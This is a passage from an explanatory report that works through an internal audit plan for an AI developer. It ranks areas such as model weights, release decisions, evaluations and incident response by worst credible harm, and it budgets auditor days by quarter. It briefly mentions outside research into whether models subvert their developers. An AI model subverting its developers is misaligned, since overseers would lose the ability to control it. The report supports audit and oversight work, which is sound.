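The table gives the three ranking inputs and the state of the criteria for each area. "Weak" assurance means outside checks miss the control that matters most. The release decisions area includes the board's power to halt a launch. Payroll, tax and purchasing had no case of their own, so their ratings are estimates.

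| Area | Worst credible harm | Speed of change | Assurance already in place | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Very high | Weeks or months | Partial | Clear on dates, vague on judgements |
| Evaluations and test environments | Very high | Weeks or months | Partial | Clear on isolation, vague on inconclusive results |
| Release decisions | Very high | Weeks | Weak | Clear on who approves, vague on how much evidence is enough |
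| Model weights and secrets | Very high | Weeks for access lists, months for systems | Partial | Clear |
| Changes to live models | Very high where an edit can weaken a safeguard | Days | Weak | Clear on approval, few on behaviour |
| Incident response | Very high | Weeks or months | Weak | Clear on legal deadlines, vague on when to stop a test |
| Suppliers | Very high for those with weights or unguarded models | Weeks | Weak for testing and data firms | Whatever the contract states |
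| Export and access controls | Very high | Days | Partial | Clear |
| Compute and investor deals | Very high | Months | Partial | Clear |
| Run rate | High | Monthly | Partial | The company's own formula |
| Copyright | High | Weeks | Partial | Licences and court rulings |
| Privacy | High | Weeks | Partial | Clear once the company sets retention periods |
| Published accounts | High | Quarterly | Strong | Clear |
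| Payroll, tax and purchasing | Moderate | Monthly | Partial | Clear |

### Two rankings of the same areas

The ranking by score uses the method in the IIA's simplified example, which adds likelihood to impact. Each area is scored on one main risk, with likelihood and impact each rated from 1 to 5. The scores are invented.

The plan ranks areas by worst credible harm to meet the minimum frequency, which requires the unit to audit every "very high" area at least once a year. Those areas come first, followed by the "high" areas and then the one "moderate" area. Within each group, areas with weaker assurance come first, and ties go to the faster-changing area.

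| Area | Main risk scored | Likelihood + impact | Rank by score | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Owners sue over works still in storage | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1= | 10= |
| Privacy | The company keeps conversations that users deleted | 5 + 4 = 9 | 1= | 10= |
| Changes to live models | A faulty update reaches users | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3= | 1 |
| Compute and investor deals | A large contract is missing from the accounts | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3= | 9 |
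| Run rate | The published figure is wrong | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3= | 12 |
| Published accounts | A significant error goes unnoticed | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3= | 13 |
| Export and access controls | A barred user reaches a model | 2 + 5 = 7 | 7= | 5 |
| Model weights and secrets | Somebody steals the weights | 2 + 5 = 7 | 7= | 6 |
| Payroll, tax and purchasing | Staff or suppliers receive the wrong amounts | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7= | 14 |
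| Suppliers | A model causes mass harm through a supplier | 1 + 5 = 6 | 10= | 2= |
| Release decisions | Leaders approve a model that causes mass harm | 1 + 5 = 6 | 10= | 2= |
| Incident response | A slow response turns an attack into a disaster | 1 + 5 = 6 | 10= | 4 |
| Safety framework | A required safeguard is missing when it matters | 1 + 5 = 6 | 10= | 7= |
| Evaluations and test environments | Testers miss a dangerous capability | 1 + 5 = 6 | 10= | 7= |

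If the unit audited areas in order of score and had time for only nine, it would miss the bottom five, all of which concern safety. Ranking by harm instead moves suppliers, release decisions and incident response into the top four, and copyright, privacy, the accounts and payroll each fall by at least seven places.

Giving impact more weight, as the IIA advises, doesn't help much. Doubling its weight would move the five safety areas above payroll, but only to a tie with changes to live models. The accounts would still rank higher, because a large accounting error and a mass-casualty attack both score 5, the maximum for impact.

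Ranking by harm also has a weakness, because nine of the 14 areas are rated "very high" and their order depends on judgements about assurance and speed. Export controls rank above evaluations only because the orders that impose them can change within days. A chief audit executive can reasonably change that ranking, but should tell the board why.

### How many days the unit has

The IIA's guide starts from 2,080 hours a year for each employee, or 260 eight-hour days, and lets each organisation decide most of the deductions. The invented unit has a chief audit executive and five auditors, all in post from 1 January. Each person has 30 days of leave, holidays and sickness, 15 of training, and 20 of meetings and reviews of the unit's own work. That leaves 195 days each, or 975 for the five auditors. The chief audit executive spends 80 percent of their 195 days on supervision and management, and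 the other 39 days bring the total to 1,014.

The unit sets aside 54 days to check that managers have fixed earlier findings, and 160 days for incidents and urgent requests, enough for eight incident reviews of 20 days each. The other 800 days are available for planned work.

That is a small amount for a whole company. According to thezvi, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims about whether models subvert their developers. That is about 520 working days before leave. Gomez and colleagues allot 80 to 100 days to each engagement in their sample plan. At that rate, auditing the nine areas where the worst credible harm is very high would take about 840 days, so the unit has to narrow most of its audits.

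The plan rests on these further assumptions about the company:

- It intends to list its shares the following year, and a finance team with outside testers does the routine testing of financial controls.
- It releases 17 models a year, and the evidence check for each takes two days.
- Of its suppliers, 40 can reach something sensitive, and eight of those can reach weights or a model with reduced safeguards.
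- It has signed the EU code, and the board has given the unit the risk-management assessment under Commitment 8.
- The auditors get the access they need, and the board pays separately for outside specialists.

### The plan

| Engagement | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Days | Days with three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on criteria for release decisions, the safety framework and incident response | 50 | | | | 50 | 20 |
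| Evidence check before each release | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 34 | 16 |
| Changes to live models | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| Suppliers | 40 | 60 | | | 100 | 40 |
| Release decisions | | 60 | | | 60 | 30 |
| Incident response: quarterly drills and one full audit | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Export and access controls | | | | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Model weights and secrets | 40 | | 50 | | 90 | 40 |
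| Safety framework | | | 50 | | 50 | 20 |
| Evaluations and test environments | 12 | | 12 | 70 | 94 | 34 |
| Compute and investor deals | | 40 | | | 40 | 20 |
| Run rate | | 12 | | | 12 | 0 |
| Compulsory: sample review of financial-control tests | | | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Compulsory: risk-management assessment under the EU code | | | | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| **Planned work** | **200** | **200** | **200** | **200** | **800** | **340** |
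| Follow-up of findings | 0 | 14 | 20 | 20 | 54 | 24 |
| Reserve for incidents and urgent requests | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 | 65 |
| **Total** | **240** | **254** | **260** | **260** | **1,014** | **429** |

In the first quarter, the auditors mostly do work that needs little interpretation. They list every copy of the weights, try to edit a live prompt without a reviewer, and check that test environments are closed to the internet. They also begin their supplier reviews with the eight suppliers that could do the most damage.

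The audit of release decisions tests whether the board could stop a launch in practice as well as on paper. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. At Anthropic, an independent trust can appoint most of the directors, while the founders hold a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. Auditors can check that the directors get the evidence early enough to object before a launch date becomes public, but they can't predict who would win a conflict like the one at OpenAI.

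The EU assessment is compulsory because the board decided it would be, and the financial review because the audit committee wants it before the listing. The unit limits both to the required minimum, as the IIA's guide suggests. For the EU assessment, that means checking that every serious risk in the register has an owner, a recent date and a tested control.

The plan leaves out copyright, privacy, payroll, tax, purchasing, and most work on the published accounts. The only payroll test, part of the audit of weights, checks whether the security system is updated promptly when staff leave. The chief audit executive gives the board this list of exclusions with the reasons, and names the privacy deletion test as the first work to take up if most of the reserve is still unused in October.

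### The case for putting the accounts first

A finance director could fairly call this plan reckless for a company about to list, because financial deadlines are fixed and missing one can delay the offering. National Law Review notes that Anthropic's June accounts would generally have become stale on 13 November 2026, so it needed September figures to list after that date. A company that misstates its accounts or runs out of money may also be unable to pay its safety staff.

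If nobody else can test the financial controls, the unit should do it. The 150 controls in the earlier example would take 3,750 hours, or about 469 days, leaving 331 days for everything else. That is enough for audits of changes to live models, suppliers, release decisions and incident response, which together take 310 days, but not for audits of model weights or evaluations. Using outside testers would be better, because people who can test a payment approval are easier to find than people who can audit a dangerous-capability evaluation.

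A more serious objection is that the auditors lack criteria. If they examine a vague commitment, managers can dispute every finding, and the board may conclude that safety audits produce only arguments. The plan therefore starts with advice. In the first quarter, two auditors split the main commitments into five parts, as in the Anthropic example, and the owners fill the gaps in writing by 31 March. After that, the auditors use the stricter reading of anything still unclear.

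Auditors who help to design something have a conflict of interest if they later audit it. The Chartered IIA, the profession's body in the UK and Ireland, says internal auditors must recognise and avoid or mitigate such impairments to their objectivity. The other three auditors therefore audit those areas later in the year, and the owners, not the auditors, set the criteria.

The drawback of this order is that a model released in February gets only the two-day evidence check, before the board has any assurance about the gate. In the meantime, the auditors can offer limited assurance by examining a method on paper. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether somebody could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to a dangerous level of capability. METR made recommendations from the documentation alone, without accessing the weights or running its own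 tests.

### If a model crosses a new threshold

Suppose evaluations in late June show that a model has reached a new cyber threshold. Gomez and colleagues count this among the events that justify auditing an area more than once a year. The auditors add 40 days in the third quarter to check that the stronger safeguards work before release, and 40 in the fourth to repeat the audit of weights. They also bring the main audit of evaluations forward to the third quarter and move the full audit of incident response to the fourth.

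Of the extra 80 days, 20 come from handing the automated comparison of live prompts to management, 20 from halving the review of financial controls, and 40 from the reserve. That would leave the reserve empty from July to September, when an incident with the new model could do the most harm. The chief audit executive should ask the board for outside specialists in the same week that the evaluators report.

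### If the unit has three people

Halving the team to two auditors cuts its time by more than half, from 1,014 days to 429, because the chief audit executive still spends most of the year on supervision and management. After follow-up and a smaller reserve, 340 days remain for planned work. The last column of the plan shows how they are divided.

Every area with a very high worst credible harm still gets an audit, but some get only 20 person-days, or two people for two weeks. That is uncomfortably close to the one-week visits that missed the danger at Texas City. In each of these areas, the auditors should thoroughly test one important control, such as the one that stops a person from copying the weights alone, and tell the board that they have examined nothing else there. They would check the evidence for only the eight most capable of the 17 releases.

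A small unit also has more reason to share the work with outside specialists, which auditors call co-sourcing. Gomez and colleagues point out that internal staff can handle the most sensitive material while outsiders do the rest. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit unit in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. At an AI developer, specialists could start by auditing suppliers and evaluations, while the two employees audit model weights and release decisions. If the board won't pay for specialists, the chief audit executive should tell the directors which areas have had only a two-week audit, so that they don't assume every area on the schedule was audited thoroughly.
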